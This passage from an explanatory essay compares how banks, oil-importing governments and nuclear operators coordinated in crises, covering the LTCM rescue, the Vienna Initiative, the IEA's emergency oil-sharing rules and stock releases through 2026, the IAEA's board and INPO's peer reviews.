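Bear Stearns and the French bank Crédit Agricole declined to contribute. Bear Stearns processed LTCM's trades as its clearing broker, and it argued that this already exposed it enough. Its refusal angered the other firms, which had to cover the gap but could not compel it to contribute.

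Fed officials hosted the meetings and explained the danger, but stayed out of the working groups and the bargaining over terms. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the Fed had put none of its own funds at risk and had made no promises (Federal Reserve Board, 1998).

Firms were invited only if they had a large stake in LTCM and enough capital to help. The Richmond Fed notes that every participating firm would have lost heavily on its own loans to the fund or investments in it if LTCM had failed. Only 16 firms took part in the final talks, so most of the fund's counterparties were protected without paying.

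The fourteen owners supervised the fund through an oversight committee, sold most of its remaining positions and had their money back by the end of 1999. Their cooperation ended with the fund and did not produce a coordinating body. A separate group of twelve large banks formed in January 1999 to recommend better ways of managing risk between trading partners. That April, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the main policy question was how to limit excessive borrowing. Congress did not require most large hedge-fund managers to register with a regulator until 2010.

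The New York Fed tried the same method for Lehman Brothers. On Friday 12 September 2008 it called in the heads of the big Wall Street firms and told them to find a private solution. The firms were ready to finance Lehman's worst assets so that Barclays could buy the rest. But British regulators would not waive a rule requiring Barclays' shareholders to vote first, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The Lehman plan needed the consent of a foreign regulator that was not at the meeting, while the 1998 rescue needed only an agreement among the firms, which they could reach in a day.

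### Why each bank might leave because the others might

By 2008 Western European banks owned most of the banking system in much of central, eastern and southeastern Europe. They had borrowed cheaply at home and passed the money to subsidiaries, which lent out more than local depositors had put in. Many of the loans were in foreign currency. In Hungary these made up 61 per cent of all lending in 2008, according to the European Investment Bank's *Ten years of the Vienna Initiative* (2019), a collection of essays by participants. If the parent banks withdrew their money and the forint fell, borrowers who earned forints and owed euros or Swiss francs would owe more in forints.

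After Lehman's failure, the parent banks were short of cash themselves. Each had a reason to cut its exposure, although all of them would lose less if none did. A simplified example with two banks, A and B, shows the problem. Each owns a subsidiary in the same country and must choose whether to keep funding it (stay) or pull the money out (withdraw). The invented numbers give each bank's loss in billions of euros, with A's loss first.

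| | B stays | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 1, 1 | 8, 2 |
| **A withdraws** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

If both stay, the country has a recession and each bank loses 1 on bad loans. If only A withdraws, it loses 2 by selling in a hurry, while B loses 8 because the currency falls and its borrowers cannot repay. If both withdraw, there are few buyers and each loses 5.

A does best by doing whatever B does. If B stays, A loses 1 by staying and 2 by withdrawing. If B withdraws, A loses 8 by staying and 5 by withdrawing. Usually A is unsure what B will do. If A thinks B will withdraw with probability *p*, it expects to lose 1 + 7*p* by staying and 2 + 3*p* by withdrawing. Withdrawing is better once *p* is above one quarter, so A may leave even though it thinks B will probably stay. B makes the same calculation about A, and both can end up losing 5 when they could have lost 1.

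In this version a believable promise to stay solves the problem, because a bank that expects the other to stay gains nothing by leaving. Now suppose that a bank that leaves while the other stays gets out before the currency falls and loses only 0.5 billion. Withdrawing is then better whatever the other bank does, so neither can trust the other's promise unless someone changes the payoffs. If a public lender offers funding worth 1 billion to each bank that stays, promises can work again, because neither bank loses anything when both stay and a bank that leaves alone still loses 0.5 billion.

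### The Vienna Initiative

The banks were the first to ask for coordination. On 27 November 2008 the chairmen of Erste, Intesa Sanpaolo, KBC, Raiffeisen, Société Générale and UniCredit wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20. They wanted more liquidity for the region, stronger deposit insurance, more lending by international institutions and some leniency from regulators.

*Global financial crisis*, by Berglöf and Nagy Mohacsi, describes the response from inside the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which invests in the former communist countries. Some banks had approached the EBRD for support one by one, and its staff decided that separate deals would miss the larger danger. Austria was home to several of the parent banks, and in December its finance ministry agreed to host an urgent meeting that the EBRD had proposed. Officials from about six home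 countries and seven host countries met in Vienna with the IMF and the international lenders on 23 January 2009, 130 days after Lehman's bankruptcy and 57 days after the chairmen's letter. The participants considered the name "Vienna Club" but chose "Vienna Initiative" because nothing they agreed would be binding.

The money came next. On 27 February the EBRD, the World Bank and the European Investment Bank (the EU's lending arm) promised €24.5 billion for the region over two years, including support for parent banks that kept their exposure. By the end of 2010 they had lent €33 billion. They met each of seventeen banking groups to work out what it needed:

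- Austria: Erste, Raiffeisen, Hypo Alpe-Adria and Volksbank International
- Greece: Alpha Bank, Eurobank EFG, National Bank of Greece and Piraeus Bank
- Italy: Intesa Sanpaolo and UniCredit
- Sweden: Nordea and Swedbank
- elsewhere: BayernLB (Germany), KBC (Belgium), Société Générale (France), NLB (Slovenia) and the Nordic-German DnB NORD

The banks signed letters of commitment country by country, in five countries with IMF and EU rescue programmes. They agreed to maintain their overall exposure to each subsidiary, as long as there was enough sound lending to do, and to keep it well capitalised. If the host country's stress test showed that a subsidiary needed more capital, the parent bank would supply it. International loans depended on the banks signing these letters and acting on them, so the Initiative relied on incentives as well as promises.

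| Country | Main agreement with the banks, 2009 | Banks' exposure by late September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 26 March | Broadly maintained |
| Serbia | 27 March | Broadly maintained |
| Hungary | 19 May | Down somewhat |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 22 June | Up |
| Latvia | 11 September | Down somewhat |

Latvia's banks signed the letter less than two weeks before the review that produced these results, so the fall there is weak evidence about the letter's effect. Sweden's central bank had already been informally pressing the Nordic parent banks not to strain Latvia.

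The banks preferred a single promise for the whole region, which would have let them move money between countries. The official side refused because it could not have monitored such a promise, and because a bank could have met it in Romania by withdrawing money from a country without a rescue programme. It also declined to guarantee the banks' loans. Each country's letters lapsed when its programme ended.

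A bank qualified by owning a significant subsidiary in one of the programme countries. Ukraine had an IMF programme and met with its foreign banks in January and February 2009, but obtained no letters. Its economy was in deeper trouble, and Russian banks, which were not part of the group, owned more of its banking system than EU banks did.

### Did the banks that signed lend more steadily?

The main study, *Taming the herd?* (de Haas, Korniyenko and colleagues, 2015), uses data on more than 350 banks in emerging Europe to compare credit growth during the crisis at domestic banks, foreign banks that took part in the Initiative and other foreign banks. Domestic and foreign banks both cut credit sharply, but the foreign banks in the Initiative were relatively stable lenders. An earlier version, *Foreign Banks and the Vienna Initiative* (2012), reached the same result with 1,294 banks. Both versions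 also tested whether banks had kept their promises in some countries by cutting credit more in countries where they had signed nothing, and found no evidence of this.

Banks decided for themselves whether to join, so those that signed may have already been different, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Glocker and Url (2025) found in *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism* that banks with weaker balance sheets were more likely to take part. Weak banks tend to cut lending hardest, and if that were the only difference, the comparison would understate the Initiative's effect. But a bank with large subsidiaries in the region had more to lose by leaving, and might have signed a promise it would have kept anyway. Banks that signed also had access to the development banks' money, so it is hard to separate the effect of signing from the effect of the money. De Haas also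 worked for the EBRD, which had helped to set up the Initiative.

Glocker and Url studied the share prices of 55 Western European banks from 2007 to 2016: 15 in the Initiative, 15 active in the region but outside it, and 25 with no business there. After removing the effect of general market movements, they found that the volatility of participants' shares roughly tripled between the pre-crisis period and the crisis years, while it roughly doubled for the other two groups. The participants' shares also moved together much more closely than before. Glocker and Url interpret this as investors treating the participants as one risk and selling their shares as a group. Announcements by the Initiative reduced this herding, which suggests that investors believed the promises but does not show that borrowers in Romania or Serbia got more credit.

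The other studies Glocker and Url review have mixed results. One found that credit fell less in countries the Initiative targeted, another that stable lending was concentrated among participating subsidiaries, and a third that lending contracted despite the support. On balance, the evidence favours a modest effect on lending. The large IMF and EU programmes ran in the same countries at the same time and could account for part of that effect.

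### Moral hazard, collusion and pressure

Critics of both rescues worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. In *Too Big to Fail?*, a paper for the free-market Cato Institute, Kevin Dowd argues that the Fed's intervention was misguided, that LTCM would have survived without it, and that it helped the fund's owners and managers. The terms of the two offers support the claim about the owners. The fourteen firms paid $3.625 billion for 90 per cent of the fund, which values the 10 per cent left to the old owners at about $400 million. Buffett had offered them $250 million. McDonough replied that the owners took "a severe hit", and Fleming and Liu add that the partners had to run the fund on limited salaries and without bonuses.

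It is less clear whether LTCM would have survived without the Fed. Buffett's offer shows that a private buyer existed, but it lapsed within hours, and nobody knows whether he would have made another. Greenspan, quoted in CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998), said that a seizure of markets could have damaged "the economies of many nations", including America's. The Congressional Research Service noted that economists disagree even on whether systemic risk exists. The better objection to the rescue is that it gave the lenders little reason to be more careful, since they had financed the fund without checking it closely and still recovered their rescue money within about fifteen months.

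In eastern Europe, public lenders supported banks whose lending had helped cause the trouble. Boris Vujčić, who chaired the Initiative in 2019, accepts part of this criticism, writing in the European Investment Bank's volume that Western banks had lowered their lending standards to win market share. The campaign group Bankwatch's *Vienna Initiative* goes further and treats the arrangement as regulatory capture, with regulators serving the industry they are meant to control. The refusal to guarantee the banks' loans and the requirement to recapitalise subsidiaries both count against that charge, but the six chairmen had asked for more international lending and received it.

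Bankwatch also argued in 2012 that the EBRD had no clear evidence that the Initiative worked. It quoted a passage from the working paper by de Haas and his co-authors, which said that nobody had compared banks inside the Initiative with banks outside it. De Haas and his co-authors went on to make that comparison in the same paper, so the passage appears to describe the gap they meant to fill.

Competitors who agree on terms in private may collude. In 1998 the firms inspected a rival fund's trading positions, which could have let them sell before the fund did. They had no statutory protection such as American antitrust law gives oil companies that coordinate in an emergency, and no official watched the bargaining because the Fed was absent from it. The Vienna promises were less worrying for customers because the banks agreed to maintain supply, which a cartel normally restricts. The banks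 also made these promises to the authorities in each host country. Officials from the European Commission's competition department attended the Initiative's first full meeting, in September 2009, and the department's state aid rules forced one banking group to pull back from the region.

The authorities also pressed firms to do things that no law required. McDonough insisted that "no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone", and the two refusals partly support his claim. However, Bear Stearns was a securities firm, and the Fed was not its main supervisor. The Fed was the main supervisor of banks such as Chase, and an invitation from a supervisor is hard to refuse. In eastern Europe the host governments had no power over the parent banks, and the development banks used conditional loans to influence those banks. Berglöf and Nagy Mohacsi credit the Initiative's success more to aligned incentives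 than to legal authority. They helped run it, so they are not neutral, but the chairmen's letter supports their view by showing that at least six banks wanted coordination before any official asked them to cooperate.

### The revival of 2012

By late 2011 the banks' own regulators were adding to the pressure to cut lending abroad. The euro area's debt crisis had weakened the parent banks, and in October EU leaders told them to raise their capital quickly. In November Austria's authorities limited new lending by some of their banks' foreign subsidiaries to 110 per cent of new local deposits, without consulting the countries affected. A subsidiary could be a small part of its parent's business and still be one of the largest banks in the host country. Raiffeisen's Albanian subsidiary, for instance, quickly sold Albanian government debt worth 3 per cent of the country's GDP to help its parent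 meet a capital target.

Officials relaunched the group as "Vienna Initiative 2.0" on 16 January 2012 and briefed the banks the next day. The original initiative had asked banks to keep their money in the region, but the new one accepted that many banks had to shrink and asked home and host authorities to coordinate so that the withdrawal stayed orderly. Its members adopted principles for this coordination in March and a mission statement in July. They also appointed a chairman, Marek Belka of Poland's central bank, and a steering committee. Albania joined the committee in January 2013 to represent host countries outside the EU, and a banker joined that July. Ukraine became a member of the initiative in 2012 and Cyprus in 2017.

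The group could no longer obtain commitments. Participants may ignore its recommendations, and members rejected a proposal for four groups to put the principles into practice, partly because the EU was building its own system of bank supervision. Between June 2011 and December 2015, foreign banks cut their funding to the region, excluding Russia and Turkey, by $165 billion, or 6 per cent of its GDP. This was almost two and a half times the cut in the three years after the 2008 crisis. GlobalCapital's *Vienna Initiative* observed that the region was better able to bear the later cuts because local savers were putting away more money.

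The Initiative's clearest later success was for countries outside the EU. In October 2015 the European Banking Authority signed an agreement with supervisors from Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Macedonia, Montenegro and Serbia that made it easier for them to join the meetings where supervisors of a cross-border bank share information. Also in 2015, when Greek parent banks came under severe pressure, Macedonia's central bank governor asked the Initiative for help on behalf of Macedonia, Serbia and Albania, but the host supervisors still struggled to find out what the restructuring plans meant for the Greek-owned banks in their countries.

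## Oil: the International Energy Agency after the 1973 embargo

The promises that banks made in the Vienna Initiative lapsed when each country's rescue programme ended. After the 1973 oil embargo, oil-importing governments wanted lasting commitments, so they wrote them into a treaty that is still in force. The treaty created the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now coordinates the emergency oil reserves of 32 countries.

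### From the embargo to the treaty

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On 17 October Arab oil producers agreed to cut output, and within days they had stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. Over the following months the benchmark price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65.

According to the official history of the IEA, European members of the OECD had agreed before the 1973 embargo to share oil in a shortage. Each country would get supplies in proportion to its normal consumption, with a tenth held back for hardship cases, and fifteen oil companies would advise. But the OECD could start the scheme only by unanimous decision, and nobody proposed it because unanimity could not be reached. The companies' advisory group never met. Ulf Lantzke, later the IEA's first executive director, blamed the failure to use the scheme on faith in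 the oil market, fear of offending the exporters and, above all, a lack of information.

In December Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed that the consuming countries act together. Thirteen governments met at the Washington Energy Conference on 11 February 1974, 117 days after the first production cuts. France rejected the plan for a follow-up group, and the other twelve governments drafted a treaty without France. Most Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, so the drafters did most of their work after the emergency had eased.

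According to New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, the OECD's council established the agency on 15 November 1974, and governments signed its founding treaty in Paris three days later. Council decisions required unanimity, but a member could abstain without blocking a decision or being bound by it, as France, Finland and Greece did.

The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal cites the IEA as proof that governments can create an international body quickly. The IEA was created 394 days after the first oil cuts. That is about twice as long as the Financial Stability Board took after Lehman's failure, but still quick for a treaty that obliges its members to share oil.

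### Stocks, triggers and votes

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's official law site) first required each member to hold reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports. In November 1976 the Governing Board, on which every member government sits, decided to raise this to 90 days. Members can also count stand-by oil production and the ability to switch to other fuels toward this requirement. Net oil exporters need not hold reserves.

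The sharing system starts for the whole group when supplies fall by at least 7 per cent of normal consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent, or by 10 per cent if supplies fall by at least 12 per cent, and members share the remaining oil. Under a separate rule, a single country that loses more than 7 per cent bears the first 7 per cent itself, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their consumption.

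The drafters had seen unanimity paralyse the OECD, so they made the IEA's emergency measures take effect unless its Governing Board stops them. The secretariat, not the members, decides whether a loss of oil supply has reached the threshold. A committee of officials meets within 48 hours to check the figures and reports to the Governing Board within another 48. The Board then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to stop the measures. Otherwise, members must carry them out within 15 days.

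Blocking oil sharing takes a special majority. Each country has three general votes, plus a share of 100 votes based on oil consumption. The United States has 45 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 10, while nine countries have only three. To prevent general sharing, opponents need 60 per cent of the 190 votes and the support of at least 23 of the 30 countries in the voting table. To refuse help to a single country, they need 27 countries. So neither one large consumer nor a group of small ones can block sharing alone.

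The consumption votes are badly out of date. South Korea has one, the same as Denmark, although South Korea uses many times more oil. The Board is supposed to review the weights every year but can change them only unanimously.

### A 10 per cent shortfall shared among three members

Suppose countries A, B and C form the group and together use 1 million barrels a day. Exporters cut supplies by 100,000 barrels a day, mostly to B. This is a 10 per cent loss, so each country must reduce consumption by 7 per cent. That saves 70,000 barrels a day and leaves a gap of 30,000, which the three fill from their reserves in proportion to the stocks they must hold, and therefore to their normal net imports.

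| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Normal net imports | 300 | 240 | 60 | 600 |
| Imports lost | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Oil still available | 570 | 230 | 100 | 900 |
| Permitted consumption | 558 | 279 | 93 | 930 |
| Drawn from reserves | 15 | 12 | 3 | 30 |
| Supply right | 543 | 267 | 90 | 900 |
| Oil given or received | gives 27 | receives 37 | gives 10 | 0 |

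A country's supply right is its permitted consumption minus what it must take from its reserves. B has a right to 267 but has only 230, so it receives 37 from A and C, which have more than their rights. B pays them the going commercial price. With sharing, B uses 7 per cent less oil, like the others, instead of losing 23 per cent of its supply.

C lost nothing, but its drivers and factories must still cut back so that it can send oil to B. This is politically difficult, which is why the drafters made sharing automatic. Consumers also bear most of the loss. The three countries hold 54 million barrels in storage, equal to 90 days of imports, and at 30,000 barrels a day that storage would last almost five years.

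### Who may join

Sixteen governments signed the treaty: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Norway helped draft the treaty, but it was about to become a large oil producer and did not want an automatic duty to supply others. It joined under a special agreement that lets it decide how much to contribute in an emergency, and it does not appear in the voting table.

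Only OECD members may join the IEA, and the Governing Board decides on each request by majority. According to Journals of India, the agency first expanded in 1976, when Greece joined. France stayed out until 1992 because it did not want to confront Arab producers in a group led by the United States. Staying out made less practical difference than its formal status suggests, since France took part in the IEA's first stock release, in 1991, as a non-member.

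The OECD rule became more awkward as oil demand moved to Asia. Members accounted for more than 60 per cent of global energy demand at the founding and about 40 per cent by the mid-2010s, according to The Indian Express' *India seeks to join IEA*. In 2015 the IEA created association, a status short of membership. Associates join policy discussions and programmes but do not take part in decisions, and they have no treaty duty to hold stocks or share oil. China was among the first associates, and India followed in 2017. In July 2026 Nigeria became the fourteenth associate and the first from the exporters' cartel OPEC. Members and associates together then represented more than 80 per cent of demand, according to Reuters' *Nigeria becomes first Opec member to join IEA as an associate* (2026).

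India wants a vote in the IEA and asked for full membership in October 2023. The IEA (2024) announced the following February that ministers had agreed to open talks. Two years later, Hindustan Times' *India’s full membership in final stages* reported that Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, had said the bid was in its "final stages". In October 2026, the IEA (2026) website still listed India as an associate.

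Substantial obstacles to India's membership remain. India is outside the OECD, so members would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty. They would also have to agree unanimously on new voting weights, and others would lose influence because India would be the group's second-largest oil consumer, after the United States. India would also need to hold 90 days of oil imports, while Indian officials have put the country's public and commercial storage at about 74 days in total.

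Members are considering admitting other countries outside the OECD. In February 2026 they invited Brazil to begin the process of joining. The United States threatened to leave unless the IEA scaled back its work on climate change. Any member can leave on twelve months' notice.

### Oil companies and antitrust law

Governments have the rights and duties under the treaty, but companies own most of the cargoes. If one country must send oil to another, somebody has to work out which tanker can change course and which refinery can use the crude it carries. The treaty therefore requires the secretariat to consult oil companies before it declares a shortage, and to convene an industry advisory board by the time emergency measures begin. The IEA made this Industry Advisory Board a standing group. Its members advise on how to carry out the measures but have no vote on whether to take them.

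This kind of cooperation looks much like a cartel. In the United States, competitors who tell one another where their cargoes are going and agree on who will supply whom would ordinarily risk prosecution and private lawsuits for three times the damage. American companies were too important to the oil trade for the system to work without them, so Congress gave them a defence in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975. Under a Voluntary Agreement adopted the next year, a company facing an antitrust claim can defend itself by proving that it was acting within the IEA's emergency programme, unless it acted in order to injure competition.

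Congress also set conditions for the meetings in *42 USC 6272* (OpenJurist). When companies meet to carry out a voluntary agreement, a full-time federal employee must call and chair the meeting. The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, must receive the agenda in advance. Congressional committees, consumers and other oil firms may attend. The rules are looser for the IEA's own bodies, which can meet in private and without an American official in the chair.

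The protection originally covered only the allocation system (Federal Register, 1998). In July 1984 the Governing Board decided that members could also release stocks together in disruptions that the sharing rule did not cover. Congress did not extend the protection to these joint releases until 1998, so for 14 years American companies had no clear protection when they advised on the measure the IEA was most likely to use.

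### Six stock releases

The 1984 decision followed a failure during the Iranian revolution of 1979. The group's losses stayed below 7 per cent, so the sharing system did not start, but importers bid against one another for cargoes and prices more than doubled. From then until 2026, members never activated general sharing and released stocks instead, as they did again in the Iran war.

| Decision | Cause | Volume |
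|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | plan for 2.5 million barrels a day, including fuel savings |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | Iran war | 400 million barrels pledged |

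In 2026 members pledged more than twice the 182.7 million barrels released in two rounds in 2022, the previous record according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The war began on 28 February and cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. Birol called an extraordinary meeting on 10 March, and all 32 members agreed to the release the next day (IEA, 2026), whereas in 1973 similar governments could not agree even to activate a plan they already had.

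The agency could act in eleven days because its members already had 1.2 billion barrels of public emergency stocks and another 600 million that companies held under government orders. Without the treaty's stock rule, many members would probably have stored less.

Even so, the reserves were small compared with the lost supply. Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026) reports that by May members had released about 164 million barrels, while Gulf producers had lost more than 1 billion and were keeping over 14 million barrels a day off the market. At that rate the whole pledge would cover less than a month. The IEA (2026) said in March that reopening the strait mattered more than releasing reserves.

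The oil arrived slowly because each member released its share on a timetable suited to "national circumstances". On 7 October about 100 million barrels had still not reached the market. By then diesel was the main problem, and Washington had threatened to stop exporting it to Europe unless European governments did more to bring down prices. The G7 countries had responded on 2 October by agreeing to release up to 100 million barrels over four months. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reported that EU governments regarded this as completing their March pledges, not adding to them.

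All seven G7 countries belong to the IEA, but they settled the dispute outside it, while one member threatened to withhold fuel from others. The IEA was created in large part to prevent that kind of behaviour. Its treaty has rules for dividing oil in a shortage, but in a voluntary stock release each government decides how fast it delivers. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that the Governing Board agreed on 15 October that members would finish promptly, and the Board could do little more than that.

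Releases then sped up, reaching 349 million barrels by 6 November, and the IEA expected about 420 million by the end of February 2027, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). Much of the late oil will arrive when crude is no longer scarce. The IEA expected supply to exceed demand by about 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026, because Gulf exports had recovered and high prices had reduced consumption. Diesel was still scarce, so the European part of the release remained useful.

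The larger harm may come in the next crisis. Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026) reported that the American reserve fell to 282.7 million barrels in mid-October, its lowest since 1982. The United States now exports more oil and fuel than it imports, so the 90-day rule does not oblige it to refill the reserve.

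## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union could not join the International Energy Agency, which admits only OECD members, but it had one of the most secure seats at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from the start. After reactors failed in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, governments responded by negotiating rules through the IAEA, while the companies and state enterprises that ran reactors formed associations to inspect one another.

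### Who sits on the IAEA's Board

In January 1946, 171 days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to bring nuclear technology under international control. The United States proposed handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance, according to a work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The UN dissolved the Commission after six years of argument.

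President Dwight Eisenhower made a narrower proposal in December 1953, for an agency that would spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the bargaining from the agency's archives. The United States drafted a statute with seven friendly countries and sent it to Moscow in July 1955. The following year the eight drafters revised it with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. A conference of 86 states then approved the text with few changes, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

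The hardest question was who would sit on the Board of Governors. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year, but the Board runs the agency. The founders reserved 13 of the Board's 23 seats for "designated" members, which the outgoing Board would choose, and let the General Conference elect the other ten.

| Basis for the seat | Members of the first Board, 1957 |
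|---|---|
| Most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in a region that those five left out | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Producer of raw nuclear material, or supplier of technical help | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

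Israel said that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation" in the atomic age, and Egypt wanted any country claiming superiority to prove it. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo mined uranium, answered that without the producers there would be no agency. Belgium had a point, because the agency depended on a few countries for material and expertise, and they were unlikely to supply either to a body that could always outvote them.

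African countries fared worst under the arrangement. Some governments believed they had informally agreed that Africa and the Middle East would get two of the ten elected seats, but in 1957 the region got one, which went to Egypt. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add two seats to the Board but again elected no African country at the same session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few of its members called "second-class membership". The two extra seats took effect in 1963.

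Under the current IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice this produces 13 designated seats. The General Conference elects 22 more members for two-year terms, with a quota for each region. The Statute does not define "most advanced", so the Board decides, and it tends to choose the same countries every year. During a review that began in 1969, the United States itself said that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

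Governments can change these seats, but only slowly. When the People's Republic of China joined the IAEA in 1984, members approved an additional reserved seat to make room for it, but the change took effect only in 1990. An amendment requires a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. In 1999 the Conference voted to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but too few governments have accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

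The Statute also lets the IAEA write safety standards, but the agency can apply them to a country's own reactors only if that country asks. When a reactor at Three Mile Island failed in 1979, no international body had the right to inspect other reactors for safety.

### Three Mile Island and the American operators

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Kemeny (1979) called the initial fault unimportant in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so water must keep flowing over it. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure but stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half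 the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" in addition to obeying the government's. In December 1979, about eight months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

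INPO inspects its own members through peer review. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, describes how the reviews worked at the time. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. Nobody could review their own employer's plants.

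The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. Writing the report, and sometimes going through it with INPO's president, took another week or two. The plant then had to explain how it would fix each problem.

Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers saw the report. INPO posted lessons that might help other plants on a private website, without naming the plant they came from. This secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to people from another company, but a plant's neighbours cannot find out how it performed. However, INPO met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and told the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

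INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. At the dinner that followed, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

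Sites with low grades also paid higher insurance premiums. Most plant owners bought cover for damage to their own sites from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities owned together. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally strict oversight from elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover.

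### Why the utilities listened

The best-known explanation of INPO's success is in the political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees found that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Three Mile Island showed the utilities that the public and the regulator would hold one company's failure against all of them, which gave each an interest in how the others ran their plants. American law also gave them a financial interest, since all reactor owners must contribute when the damage to the public from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

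Rees calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation". Managers came to see its standards as part of their professional duty, and they disliked looking incompetent in front of their peers. He also argues that INPO needed the NRC's backing because the NRC, unlike INPO, could close a plant.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure failed to fix safety problems before the regulator acted, but it later helped to remove the owner's top executives. From December 1984, inspectors from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported serious problems there, including operators sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. After more than two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut. INPO then organised a panel from other utilities that condemned the company's recovery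 plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

Cooperation was also easier for American utilities than it would be for most competing companies. In the 1980s they were mostly regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to maintain a pump without losing customers. The oil-spill commission expected cooperation to be harder in offshore drilling, where companies use different technology, guard it from competitors and worry about antitrust law. It still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, and insisted that it be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby group. But in 2011 the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety within the API.

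### What a government must report

During a test in the early hours of 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire. The Soviet government told no other country. Two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm on their way in, and Sweden traced the contamination to the east. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

Governments quickly agreed on a remedy. In four weeks in July and August, their experts drafted two treaties at the IAEA, one on notification and one on emergency help. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September 1986, 153 days after the explosion. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the first day, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986). It has been in force since 27 October 1986. The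 Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The government responsible must immediately notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, any states that may be affected, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply the information others need to judge the danger, such as the likely cause, the size of the release and the weather.

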